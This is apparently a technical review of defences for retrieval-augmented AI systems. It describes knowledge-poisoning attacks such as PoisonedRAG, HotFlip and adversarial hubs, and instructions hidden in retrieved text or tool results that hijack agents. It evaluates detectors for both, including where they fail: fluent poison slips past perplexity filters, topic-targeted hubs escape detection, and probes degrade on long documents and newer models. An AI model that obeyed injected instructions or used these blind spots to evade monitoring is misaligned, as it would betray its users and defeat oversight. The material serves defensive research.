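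The filter works well on garbled text. Some attacks choose tokens only to raise a passage's similarity to a question, which often produces a string of unrelated words. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model. Ordinary Natural Questions documents scored 143. Documents altered by HotFlip, one such attack, scored 989 when aimed at one retriever and 5,726 when aimed at another. They scored only 113 against a third retriever, but there the attack got a planted document retrieved just 18% of the time. Grammatical text can stand out too. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), an attack that makes the model refuse to answer had a higher perplexity than PoisonedRAG, probably because it joins hand-written phrases that don't fit together well.

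Poison written by a language model can have lower perplexity than ordinary documents, because the model builds sentences from probable tokens, while real passages contain rare names, figures and sentences cut off at the edge of a chunk. In tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, two fluent attacks had perplexities of 119 and 74, compared with 143 for ordinary documents. *MIRAGE* (2025), which presents another fluent attack, found the same typical perplexity for its poison and ordinary documents.

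In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, planted texts also did not have higher perplexity than clean ones. Mohanty and colleagues give the AUROC in those experiments as 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO. At 0.25, a random planted text has higher perplexity than a random clean one only a quarter of the time, so a perplexity filter would discard mostly clean text first. Likewise, in tests of *ADMIT* (2025), an attack on automated fact-checking, with 100 planted and 900 clean passages per dataset, the filter flagged over 60% of the clean passages and fewer than 20% of the planted ones. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports results closer to chance.

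| Poisoned text | Source of the measurement | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, MS-MARCO | Original experiments, cited by Mohanty and colleagues | 0.12 |
| ADMIT, fact-checking | *ADMIT* | 0.23 |
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | Original experiments, cited by Mohanty and colleagues | 0.25 |
| Written by GPT-4o | *GraphRAG under Fire* | 0.53 |
| Written by Llama | *GraphRAG under Fire* | 0.68 |
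| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | Kumar and Sahaym | 0.77 |
| PoisonedRAG template, medical documents | Kumar and Sahaym | 0.99 |

PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions texts appear twice in the table. Detection is well below chance in the original experiments and well above it in Kumar and Sahaym's, which scored the texts with GPT-2. *PoisonedRAG* names cl100k_base as its model, but that is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and does not assign probabilities to them. It is therefore unclear how the original scores were computed, and the figures of 0.25 and 0.12 deserve less weight than their frequent citation suggests. The result from *ADMIT* shows that perplexity can rank fluent poisoned text as more normal than real documents, but it does not always do so.

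A filter that removed the most fluent passages instead of the least fluent would have scored an AUROC of 0.88 on the same data, rather than 0.12. But a defender would have to know in advance whether poisoned passages are more or less fluent than clean ones, and the direction is not consistent across the table. A filter that removed unusually fluent text would also remove harmless documents that someone had edited carefully or written with a language model.

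Kumar and Sahaym set the filter's threshold at the perplexity that only 1% of clean retrieved passages exceed. On Natural Questions, the filter then missed every planted text, despite its AUROC of 0.77. The planted texts had higher perplexity than a typical clean passage but lower perplexity than the top 1%. On the medical documents, the same rule missed only 6% of planted texts. Kumar and Sahaym attribute this difference to the document collections and the models that wrote the planted texts, since removing the repeated question from the planted Natural Questions texts barely changed their score.

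### Retrieval frequency

Some documents turn up in the results of far more searches than others. Researchers call these documents hubs and the tendency hubness. It arises naturally when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, because a few points end up close to many others. An attacker can also create a hub on purpose, so that one planted item reaches many users whatever they ask. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack on image search in which a single planted item became the top result for over 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

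Their detector scans the whole store instead of checking one question at a time. It runs thousands of sample queries, some taken from random documents and some from the centres of topic clusters, and records which documents come back. Every search returns *k* documents, so in a store of *N* documents the average one appears in a share *k*/*N* of searches. With *k* = 20 and 5,000 documents, that is 0.4%. Habler and colleagues put the rate for hubs at 20% to 50% or more. The detector gives extra weight to high positions in the results and converts each document's weighted rate *h* into a score:

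*z* = (*h* − median) / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the documents' rates and the median rate. A few extreme hubs would inflate a standard deviation, making those hubs look less extreme, but they hardly affect a median.

A second measure separates hubs from documents that are merely popular within their subject. The detector sorts the queries into *C* topic clusters, finds the share *p*_c of a document's hits that comes from each cluster, and computes

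spread = −Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c / ln *C*

The spread is 1 if the hits come evenly from every topic and 0 if they all come from one. Planted hubs aimed at all queries had a spread of 0.92. The detector also makes small random changes to the query embeddings to see whether a document keeps appearing, and looks for near-duplicates. The final score is a weighted sum in which the frequency score has a weight of 1.0, the spread 0.3 and the stability test 0.2.

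Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections and five in FiQA, a set of financial questions and documents. Each collection had about 5,000 items. In both image collections, the detector ranked nine of the ten hubs in its top ten and all ten in its top 20. In FiQA, the five hubs were its top five items. These results are strong, but the evidence on text comes from only five hubs, and the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

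To measure false alarms, the researchers scanned a million MS-MARCO passages with no hubs planted. Of these, 99.9% scored below 5.0 and none reached 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. Those hubs were in collections of 5,000 items, however, so the comparison assumes that a hub would score as highly in the larger store. If the scan used 10,000 queries with 20 results each, as the earlier tests did, it returned at most 200,000 different passages. The detector would then have no information about the other 800,000 or more except that they never appeared in the results.

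Hubs aimed at a single topic are harder to find. Their spread was only 0.06, so they look ordinary on the measure that exposes general hubs. In one test, Habler and colleagues mixed ten such hubs with 15 harmless general ones. The AUROC was 0.995, yet the ten highest-scoring items were all harmless hubs. The AUROC averages over 5,000 items, so a handful of harmless items ranked above the poison barely changes it, but those are the items an analyst would see first. When the researchers restricted the queries to the targeted topic, the detector found all ten planted hubs. In practice, a defender would not know the topic and would have to scan every topic separately.

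Poison aimed at one question does not need to be a hub, a passage that is retrieved for many unrelated questions. A planted passage about the highest mountain only has to appear when someone asks about the highest mountain, as an ordinary encyclopedia article would. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, planted texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions they did not target. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with low retrieval rates may evade their detector, and they leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

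Removing identical texts, the simplest form of near-duplicate search, does not solve this problem either. Mohanty and colleagues note that it left PoisonedRAG's success rate unchanged, because a language model had written each planted text separately.

### Sensitivity to masking

RAGMask, one of two defences by Pathmanathan and colleagues, looks for documents that rank highly because of a few words. Suppose a seller adds a line about headphones to a product page for a kettle to make it appear in searches for headphones. The rest of the page is unrelated to the query, so the page's similarity to the query should fall sharply when that line is hidden.

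The defence first retrieves more documents than the generator needs. It divides each one into short segments, hides one segment at a time, and recomputes the similarity to the question. It keeps a segment if

similarity with the segment hidden + δ > original similarity

and deletes it otherwise. If the kettle page had a similarity of 0.80, which fell to 0.55 with the added line hidden, a tolerance δ of 0.05 would lead RAGMask to delete the line. RAGMask then ranks the documents again without the deleted segments and passes the best ones to the generator.

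RAGPart dilutes suspicious text instead of trying to detect it. It cuts each document into *N* fragments, embeds each fragment separately, and averages the embeddings for every combination of *k* fragments. With *N* = 5 and *k* = 3, each document gets ten averaged embeddings. RAGPart runs a search with each of the ten and keeps the documents that appear most often. The method assumes that modern retrievers tend to give part of a document an embedding similar to that of the whole.

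RAGPart averages fragment embeddings to limit how many combinations the poison can control. Suppose two of the five fragments are poisoned. If the retriever joined three fragments and embedded them as one text, nine of the ten possible combinations would contain some poison, and any amount might be enough to make the document rank highly. RAGPart's analysis assumes that after averaging, a combination is dangerous only if it contains both poisoned fragments. Only three of the ten do, so the other seven win the vote. With three poisoned fragments, seven of the ten combinations contain at least two, and the argument fails. The assumption is also an approximation, since a single fragment with an extreme embedding could dominate an average.

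Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences with four retrievers. They started from documents irrelevant to each question and used four kinds of attack to get them retrieved. Two use HotFlip to add unrelated tokens, either in one place or spread through the document. The "copied question" attack puts the user's question in the document, and AdvRAGgen uses a trained language model to rewrite the document to match the question. The table shows averages over the four retrievers, with RAGPart set to *N* = 5 and *k* = 3. An attack counts as successful if the retriever returns at least one planted document, regardless of what the generator would do with it.

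| | Natural Questions: no defence | RAGMask | RAGPart | FiQA: no defence | RAGMask | RAGPart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, one place | 44% | 3% | 0% | 54% | 1% | 0% |
| HotFlip, spread out | 40% | 6% | 3% | 53% | 3% | 2% |
| Copied question | 71% | 6% | 1% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| AdvRAGgen | 80% | 7% | 5% | 90% | 6% | 9% |
| Relevant document found, no attack | 74% | 61% | 49% | 59% | 44% | 39% |

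RAGPart and RAGMask nearly eliminated every kind of attack, including fluent ones with normal perplexity. HotFlip's success rates without a defence are low partly because the researchers limited the attack's computation. When they allowed more computation against one of the stronger retrievers, HotFlip's success rate without a defence rose from 16% to 90%, but it was still at most 2% with RAGPart and 6% with RAGMask.

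The last row of the table shows that both defences push useful documents out of the results. Neither raises an alarm, so neither has a false positive rate in the usual sense. With RAGPart, about a third of the searches that would have found a relevant document no longer did, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as minimal. With RAGMask, the loss was about 18% of such searches on Natural Questions and 25% on FiQA. Relevant documents often match a question through a few words, such as a name that occurs once, and RAGMask deletes those words for the same reason it deletes poison.

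Raising RAGMask's tolerance δ reduces the loss in retrieval accuracy but lets more attacks through. In a test on FiQA with ten-token masks, the retriever found a relevant document for 74% of questions without the defence. With δ at 0.01, this fell to 66%, and the AdvRAGgen attack succeeded 7% of the time. Raising δ to 0.05 brought retrieval back to 73%, but the attack's success rate rose to 28%.

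The defences also differ in how much computation they need. RAGMask must rerun the retriever's encoder for every masked segment while the user waits. For 20 documents of 200 tokens each and ten-token masks, that is 400 runs per question. RAGPart computes its embeddings in advance, but with these settings it must keep and search ten versions of the store.

Because the test starts from irrelevant documents, it is easier than detecting typical knowledge poisoning. A passage stating that Fuji is the highest mountain is on topic throughout. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the repeated question from PoisonedRAG's released passages and found that the retriever still returned 93% of them for their target questions. Even if RAGMask removed exactly the text that the attacker added to get the passages retrieved, most of the false statements would therefore still reach the generator.

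### Activations of a reranker

A retriever embeds questions and passages separately, so it can search millions of passages quickly but cannot directly compare the words in a question with those in a passage. Many systems therefore pass the first results to a reranker, usually a cross-encoder. It processes the question and one passage as a single text, so attention can link words across the two, and outputs a relevance score.

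Most poisoning experiments leave out reranking, although *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) measures attacks both with and without it. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* found that reranking alone can strongly reduce the success of earlier attacks, but it also presents a stronger attack to show the limits of that protection.

Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, use the reranker's activations to detect poison. Their system, CEG-RAG, applies to the reranker the idea that Tan and colleagues applied to the generator in RevPRAG. It checks whether the retrieved set contains poison, finds the chunks responsible, and replaces them with others so that the generator receives the same amount of context.

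CEG-RAG learns both tasks through multi-instance learning, in which the training labels apply to whole sets of examples. Here a set is the group of chunks retrieved for one question. The label states whether the set contains poison without stating where. In the simplest version of the method, a classifier gives each chunk a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the score of the set is that of its most suspicious chunk:

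set score = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

Suppose a clean set and a poisoned set each have five chunks, and each set's score is the maximum of its chunk scores. Training has to lower all five chunk scores to give the clean set a low score, but it has to raise only one to give the poisoned set a high score. Raising the score of an ordinary chunk would cause errors elsewhere, because similar chunks also occur in clean sets. Over many sets, training therefore gives high scores to chunks with features that occur only in poisoned sets. The chunk scores then identify the poison without any chunk labels. Other versions replace the maximum with a learned weighted average, but the reasoning is the same.

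This way of learning suits the problem, since a defender may know that an answer was corrupted without knowing which document was to blame.

On MS-MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, CEG-RAG detected over 85% of poisoned sets, located over 88.4% of the poisoned chunks, and reduced attack success by an average of 88.74%. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that had worked 90% of the time would work about 10%. Moradi and colleagues also report that the system recovered correct answers and outperformed recent alternatives.

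The paper's abstract describes the false positive rate only as very low, which could mean 1% or 0.1%. If one set in 1,000 were poisoned, 8% of alarms would be real at the higher rate and 46% at the lower. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences and found that 12 also gave no false positive rate at the threshold in use. CEG-RAG only swaps one chunk for another, so, like the Attention-Variance Filter, it can tolerate more false alarms than a system that withholds answers.

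The evidence that CEG-RAG is robust is that it worked with different reranker configurations. This shows that its signal does not depend on one particular reranker, but not how the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it. The poisoned passages in the test may also have repeated the target question, the same cue that may have inflated RevPRAG's results. A model that processes the question and passage together is especially well suited to detecting that repetition.

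### False passages that match true ones

Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that their defences cannot stop a false document that the retriever would return anyway. In their example, one passage places Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet, and another places it in Spain. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can tell the two apart, because retrievers learn what a text is about but not whether it is true.

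The argument is strongest for retrieval frequency and masking. The same questions retrieve both passages, so neither is more of a hub than the other. Hiding "Mount Everest" lowers both passages' similarity to the question by about the same amount, and hiding "Spain" changes little. Both passages are still about Everest after RAGPart averages their fragments. Masking also misses instructions hidden in a relevant page. The page ranks highly because of its genuine content, so hiding the instruction does not lower its similarity, and RAGMask leaves the page in place.

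Perplexity and reranker activations are partial exceptions, because both come from models that may have learned some facts about the world. A language model that has learned where Everest is will assign "Spain" a low probability in that sentence. But in a passage of a hundred words, one improbable word hardly changes the average. A reranker's activations might also differ between the two passages, although it is trained to judge relevance and both passages are relevant.

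No such knowledge exists for a company's refund period or a bank's new telephone number. One string of digits is about as surprising as another, so a reranker has no basis for preferring either. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that the defence against such documents belongs at the generation stage. The generator usually encodes more knowledge than a retriever, and it can compare documents that contradict one another. But if the only document on the subject gives a false telephone number, the generator has nothing to compare it with.

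## Benchmark tests of detectors for instructions hidden in retrieved text

Recognising a hidden instruction takes less knowledge of the world than recognising a false telephone number. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so an instruction in retrieved text may change the generator's activations or attention, whatever it asks for. Five published detectors rely on such a change. All did very well in their developers' tests, but several did much worse when other researchers tried them on long documents, agents that use tools, or newer models.

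### How TaskTracker works

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) define task drift as a model's departure from its user's task after it processes outside text containing an injected instruction. They count any drift as a security failure, even if the instruction is harmless, because retrieved text is supposed to be data. Their detector, TaskTracker, therefore measures how the retrieved text changes the model's activations, without trying to judge whether an instruction is malicious.

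TaskTracker runs the model twice. The first run processes only the user's request, inside a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. TaskTracker records the activation of the last token, before the model writes anything. The second run uses the same template but adds the retrieved text to the request, and TaskTracker again records the last token's activation. It then subtracts one from the other at the same layer:

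Δ = *a*(request + retrieved text) − *a*(request)

A linear probe converts this difference into a probability of injection, σ(*w*·Δ + *b*), where σ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1.

The vectors in this table are invented, and have three numbers each instead of thousands.

| Invented case | *a*(request) | *a*(request + text) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about mountains, ordinary passage | (0.2, 1.0, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.4, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) |
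| Question about mountains, passage with a hidden instruction | (0.2, 1.0, 0.5) | (1.1, 1.3, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3, −0.3) |
| Request for a translation, ordinary passage | (1.2, 0.3, 0.9) | (1.3, 0.7, 1.0) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) |

Suppose training produces *w* = (3, −1, −2) and *b* = −1. For the ordinary passage about mountains, *w*·Δ + *b* = 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2 − 1 = −1.3, which σ converts to a probability of 0.21. For the passage with the hidden instruction, the sum is 2.7 − 0.3 + 0.6 − 1 = 2.0, and the probability is 0.88.

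The translation request shows why TaskTracker subtracts the activation recorded before the model processes the passage. With an ordinary passage, the first number in the request's activation is 1.3, higher than the 1.1 in the attack, because it was already high before the passage. A probe that relied on that number alone would rank the harmless request as more suspicious than the attack. After subtraction, the translation request gets the same low score as the ordinary question about mountains.

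Abdelnabi and colleagues also built a version that replaces the linear probe with a small network. Like RevPRAG, it learns from triplets. Training moves the embedding of a request with clean text close to that of the request alone, and the embedding of a request with an injection further away. The score is the distance between the embedding of the request alone and that of the request with the text being checked.

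### TaskTracker's results

The TaskTracker dataset has more than 500,000 examples. For training, Abdelnabi and colleagues took paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and inserted ordinary tasks such as trivia questions at the beginning, middle or end. They left out malicious instructions and jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules). The test set included both, as well as coding tasks and longer documents from HotpotQA, so it measured how well the probe worked on types of attack that were not in its training data.

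They tested six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Phi-3, Mistral and Llama-3 families. At the best layer they report for each model, the linear probe had an AUROC between 0.994 and 0.999, compared with 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer. When trained on only 5% of the training set, about 40,000 examples, the probe still had an AUROC above 0.998.

An injected instruction usually changes the subject, so a probe could score well by detecting only the change of subject. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore ran a test in which the user's question and the injected question were about the same paragraph. On the smallest Phi-3 model, with 1,204 examples in each class, the AUROC was 0.999 at three of the five layers tested and at least 0.98 at the other two. However, the paper reports the same five figures for a different test, in which both tasks were translations, so one set may be a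 copying error.

A follow-up test supports the same conclusion. It used the same injected questions, but its clean paragraphs also contained those questions, phrased as part of the text. For example, a clean paragraph might say that the reader may be wondering what the capital of France is, and then give the answer. The probe's AUROC was about 0.6 at the two earliest layers tested and between 0.989 and 0.997 at the three later ones. At the later layers, the probe could distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that an author had merely mentioned.

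TaskTracker did less well on a private Microsoft dataset of about 13,000 examples, which included documents of over 10,000 tokens, computer code, several languages and subtly worded injections. The AUROC for one of the Phi-3 models was 0.934, compared with 0.996 on the public test set, so the probe ranked a random attack below a random harmless case about 16 times as often on the private data. Retraining on similar data raised the AUROC to 0.989.

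PIShield, a paper that introduces a competing detector, also reports weaknesses in TaskTracker on unfamiliar text. TaskTracker flagged 86% of clean documents from MuSiQue and 71% from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories. A badly chosen threshold could produce such rates, but no single threshold kept both false alarms and missed attacks low across all four of the paper's short-document sets.

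Harmless documents can also be full of instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues had the Mixtral model summarise 1,000 ChatGPT conversations, which naturally contained many user requests. With a plain prompt, the average distance between embeddings was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean text and 1.57 for attacks. When the prompt strongly emphasised ignoring instructions in the conversation, the average fell to 0.54. An operator who rewrites the system's prompt could therefore change the detector's false positive rate without changing the detector or the documents.

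The distances were similar whether or not the model had carried out the injected task, so TaskTracker mainly measures whether the model was exposed to that task. The 2024 experiments included only two simple attempts to evade TaskTracker, but a later public competition tested it against people who were trying to evade it.

### Detectors that read the document alone

PIShield and InstructDetector process the retrieved text on its own, without comparing it to the user's request, and look for signs that it contains an instruction.

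In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pass the document to a model as if it were a user's message and record the final token's activation at every layer. They train a separate linear probe for each layer and keep the layer whose probe is most accurate on held-out examples. The final layer was not the best, and they suggest this is because its activations are too specialised for predicting the next token.

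PIShield's training set had 10,000 clean texts, between a few words and 10,000 words long, and 10,000 texts with an added instruction. A positive label means that an instruction is present, whether or not any model would follow it. The detector used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was tested on six clean datasets and eight sets of attacks. On average, it flagged 0.5% of the clean texts and missed 1.4% of the attacks. At those rates, if one document in 1,000 contained an injection, about one alarm in six would be real.

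PIShield's error rates stayed low on long documents, where it flagged 2% of the clean texts from MuSiQue and none from NarrativeQA. But the attacks in those two sets were fairly uniform. Zou and colleagues used one hand-written instruction for all of them, changing only the question and false answer, and inserted it three times per document. They also acknowledge that PIShield may flag documents that legitimately contain instructions. Recipes and software manuals consist mostly of instructions, and the average of 0.5% does not show how often the detector would flag such documents.

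*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes InstructDetector, which uses gradients as well as activations. It also takes the last token's activation from one layer, the 14th of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It then pairs the document with the fixed reply "Sure" and computes gradients, which measure how much a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the probability of that reply. Developers normally use gradients to train a model, but InstructDetector only records them, without changing the weights. The gradients may differ for documents that contain instructions because "Sure" is a more natural reply to an instruction than to an encyclopedia article.

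InstructDetector uses the gradients of the attention weights at the same layer. There are millions of these, so it keeps only the largest value in each block, which leaves 400,000. It compresses these values to the size of the activation, combines them with the activation, and passes the result to a small neural network that predicts whether the document contains an instruction.

Wen and colleagues trained this network on 100 Wikipedia articles and 100 Wikipedia articles with an instruction inserted. It correctly classified 99.6% of new examples from the same sources and 96.9% of news articles with instructions from BIPIA, a benchmark of injection attacks. TaskTracker scored 96.0% and 89.5% on the same two tests.

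InstructDetector performed almost as well with either measurement alone as with both. On the news articles, activations gave 96.2% accuracy and gradients gave 96.3%. Combining them classified about 14 more of 2,000 cases correctly than activations alone, a small gain given that it requires computing gradients for every document. The two measurements mostly duplicate each other, perhaps because both come from the same layer of the same model.

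Wen and colleagues also measured how often BIPIA attacks succeeded after InstructDetector removed the documents it flagged. The success rate fell from 33.6% to 0.12% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and from 24.1% to 0.03% against the open model Vicuna-7B. These figures don't measure false alarms, since a detector that discarded every document would reduce attack success to zero. The paper reports accuracy but not a false positive rate. If half the documents in the news test were clean and half were poisoned, the false positive rate could be as high as 6.2% with the reported accuracy of 96.9%.

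### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measures whether the model is still attending to the user's instruction. It uses the attention from the last token of the prompt, because that attention directly affects the first word of the answer. In ordinary use, certain attention heads put much of their weight on the instruction. When the data contained an injection, those heads shifted weight from the user's instruction to the injected one. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect.

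Only a few heads show it clearly, so the detector first has to find them. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple injected instruction at the end. For each head, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation *s* of the attention on the original instruction, for normal and attacked sentences. They kept a head if

(μ_normal − *k*·*s*_normal) − (μ_attack + *k*·*s*_attack) > 0

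with *k* = 4. Suppose that a head gives the instruction 60% of its attention on normal data and 20% under attack, with standard deviations of 3 and 5 percentage points. The sum is (60 − 12) − (20 + 20) = 8, so the head passes. If the second standard deviation were 8 points, the sum would be −4 and the head would fail, despite the same difference in means.

The focus score is the average attention on the user's instruction across the heads that pass the selection rule. The detector raises an alarm when the score is low. On Llama-3-8B, the rule kept 0.3% of the heads, or about three out of 1,024. Using only those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all the heads.

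Hung and colleagues tested the detector on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, which combines pairs of simple language tasks, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a set of 116 prompts from the company deepset. Both test sets consist of single prompts, most of them short. The detector needs only 30 generated sentences and no real attacks to choose its heads, so the researchers describe it as training-free and expected the same heads to work on other data.

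### Attention Tracker on long documents and agents

Later tests contradict that expectation. In the comparison by Zou and colleagues, Attention Tracker flagged 99% of the clean documents from MuSiQue and 98% of those from NarrativeQA. It also missed an average of 55% of attacks across the eight attack sets. Hung and colleagues had found that, on Llama-3, the focus score fell only slightly as the data grew longer. But a head's attention weights sum to one, so thousands of tokens of harmless text may leave a smaller share for the original instruction. A threshold suited to short prompts would then flag nearly every long document.

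Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that the AUROC also fell, which a threshold problem alone would not cause. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks such as paying bills and encounters injections in the results of its tool calls, the average AUROC across the same five models was 0.57, close to chance, compared with 0.97 on the deepset prompts. Individual models ranged from 0.39 to 0.83, but these figures are very uncertain because memory limits restricted the test to 51 examples. On two larger benchmarks, the averages were 0.72 for agents that use tools and 0.89 for an email assistant.

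Kawasaki and Lee found a possible reason in the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B. On AgentDojo, about 42% of its heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention during an attack. Attention Tracker keeps only heads where the share falls, so it throws that information away. Their own detector, AttnDA, instead gives every head a positive or negative weight:

*w*_h = (μ_attack − μ_normal) / (*v*_attack + *v*_normal)

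Here μ and *v* are the mean and variance of the share of attention that head *h* gives to the instruction. The full formula also has a small constant that prevents extreme weights. After training on AgentDojo examples, AttnDA had an average AUROC of 0.94 on new examples from the same benchmark, while Attention Tracker reached 0.62 with the same training data. When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on other datasets, its AUROC on AgentDojo was between 0.62 and 0.65. Combining the heads better therefore helps mainly when the defender has examples from the kind of agent they want to protect.

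In the same cross-dataset test, a linear probe on final-layer activations usually scored between 0.44 and 0.61, worse than the attention methods, although it was accurate on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. The final layer also worked poorly for PIShield, so a probe on a middle layer might have transferred better.

### Exposure probes for agents

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on agents from the start. An agent's context grows over many turns as the agent calls tools, processes the results and decides what to do next. Their probe uses one activation per turn, taken at the tokens that mark the start of the model's response, before the model writes any of it.

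A turn is labeled positive if the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent later obeys it. If an agent opens a poisoned email and then looks up a clean calendar entry, the turn after the lookup is labeled negative, even though the email is still in the context. The probe therefore learns to flag an injection that has just arrived, which is often what an operator needs to know, but not an older one that the agent acts on several turns later.

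Dong and colleagues used all of AgentDojo's environments and combined four of them with four system prompts and six types of attack, which gave 92 combinations after they removed four that did not apply. They trained each probe on eight combinations and tested it on 16 others whose environment, system prompt and attack were all absent from training. The test contained thousands of turns for each of eight models (22,691 for one), which makes it far larger than Kawasaki and Lee's. The models ranged in size from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3).

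The AUROC on the 16 unfamiliar combinations was between 0.934 and 0.979, with 0.977 for Kimi-K3. For each model, Dong and colleagues report the layer that did best on those same test cases, which raises the figures, though probably only slightly, since neighbouring layers usually carried the signal too. Without retraining, a probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.965 on about 15,000 turns from two other agent benchmarks. A probe trained on English data scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo.

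These results conflict with earlier ones on where the signal comes from. Zou and colleagues found that no layer worked well in a version of Llama-3.1-8B not trained to follow instructions, and Wen and colleagues measured only 69% to 74% accuracy with such a model. Both teams concluded that instruction training creates the signal. But Dong and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 in the base versions of two Qwen models, which had not had this training. The conflict may arise because newer base models were pretrained on many more dialogues and instructions. It may also arise because the AgentDojo attacks have wording that a base model's activations easily capture, even if the model does not represent an instruction as something to follow.

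In the defence experiment, when the probe's score exceeded 0.5, the system inserted a short passage about injections at the start of the model's reasoning, and kept doing so for the next three turns, instead of raising an alarm or blocking the agent. On the hardest AgentDojo settings, this reduced attack success from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 44.0% to 7.0% for GPT-oss-20B. Qwen3.5-27B completed 92.4% of ordinary tasks without the defence and 89.7% with it. When the system inserted the passage at every turn, attack success was also zero, but the model completed only 82.4% of ordinary tasks. The probe's contribution was therefore to limit how much the defence reduced ordinary task completion. A false alarm led to some extra reasoning instead of a lost answer.

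### Computation and access

Some of the detectors can reuse computation that the generator does anyway, and some need to know the user's request. Zou and colleagues measured the times in this table for PIShield and competing detectors.

| Detector | Main computation | Time per sample | Needs the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | Two passes through the model, one of them short | 0.519 s | Yes |
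| PIShield | One pass over the document | 0.033 s | No |
| InstructDetector | One pass over the document, plus gradients | Not measured | No |
| Attention Tracker | The generator's normal pass, with attention weights saved | 0.038 s | Yes |
| Exposure probe | The generator's normal pass | Not measured | Yes, as part of the conversation |

TaskTracker is 15 times slower than PIShield, probably in part because of the choice of model or the code, since two passes alone would not explain the difference. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running the check in parallel with the answer to reduce the delay. They also found, on one model, that a probe worked as well without the special template, which could let the detector reuse more of the generator's computation.

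PIShield and InstructDetector can process each document once, when it enters the store, and keep the result for all future questions. For a fixed document collection, the time per sample then hardly matters, and even computing InstructDetector's gradients may be practical. An agent that opens new webpages and emails while it works cannot process them in advance. In that setting, the exposure probe needs the least compute because it adds only a small calculation to each turn.

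Attention Tracker is fast but can use a lot of memory. Kawasaki and Lee found that saving the attention weights for an input of 2,048 tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while saving activations raised it only to 2.2. Standard code stores a weight for every pair of tokens in every head. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so an input ten times as long would need about 100 times as much extra memory, or nearly 800 gigabytes. The detector uses only the last token's weights, so storing just those would avoid most of the extra memory.

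All five detectors need white-box access to a model, but it does not have to be the model that answers the user. Wen and colleagues protected GPT-3.5-Turbo with a detector that ran on Llama. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the records of agents built on other models, and its probe detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did. A customer of a closed model could therefore use a small open model to screen for injections. The small model might miss an injection that only a more capable model can interpret, such as one in a language the small model handles poorly.

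A defender with no access to the model's internals can use the agent's log instead. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small network on recorded tool calls, their arguments and results, and the agent's stated reasoning. On an artificial benchmark, it identified hijacked runs with an F1 score of 0.983 and flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an injection. The network classifies each run by whether an injection succeeded, so the agent has usually taken at least one harmful action before the run is flagged. It also labels each step, with one label for injections that the agent encountered but resisted.

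### Tests on newer models

The published results for TaskTracker and Attention Tracker date from 2024 and come from models that developers have since replaced several times. The exposure probes show that 2026 models still contain a strong signal. Gupta and Tembey tested whether the older methods can detect this signal in two 2026 models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each detector the same 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, each with a clearly marked task and a block of external content.

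| Detector | AUROC in developers' tests | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Not reported | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.97–1.00 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Exposure probe | 0.93–0.98 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Gupta and Tembey adapted the methods to their own prompts, which may have put PIShield at a disadvantage. PIShield normally processes only the document, where any instruction is suspicious. In their test it processed the whole prompt, which contained the user's instruction in both harmless and attacked cases. They also deliberately chose difficult attacks. The scores therefore do not show that the detectors have become worse at the tasks their developers set.

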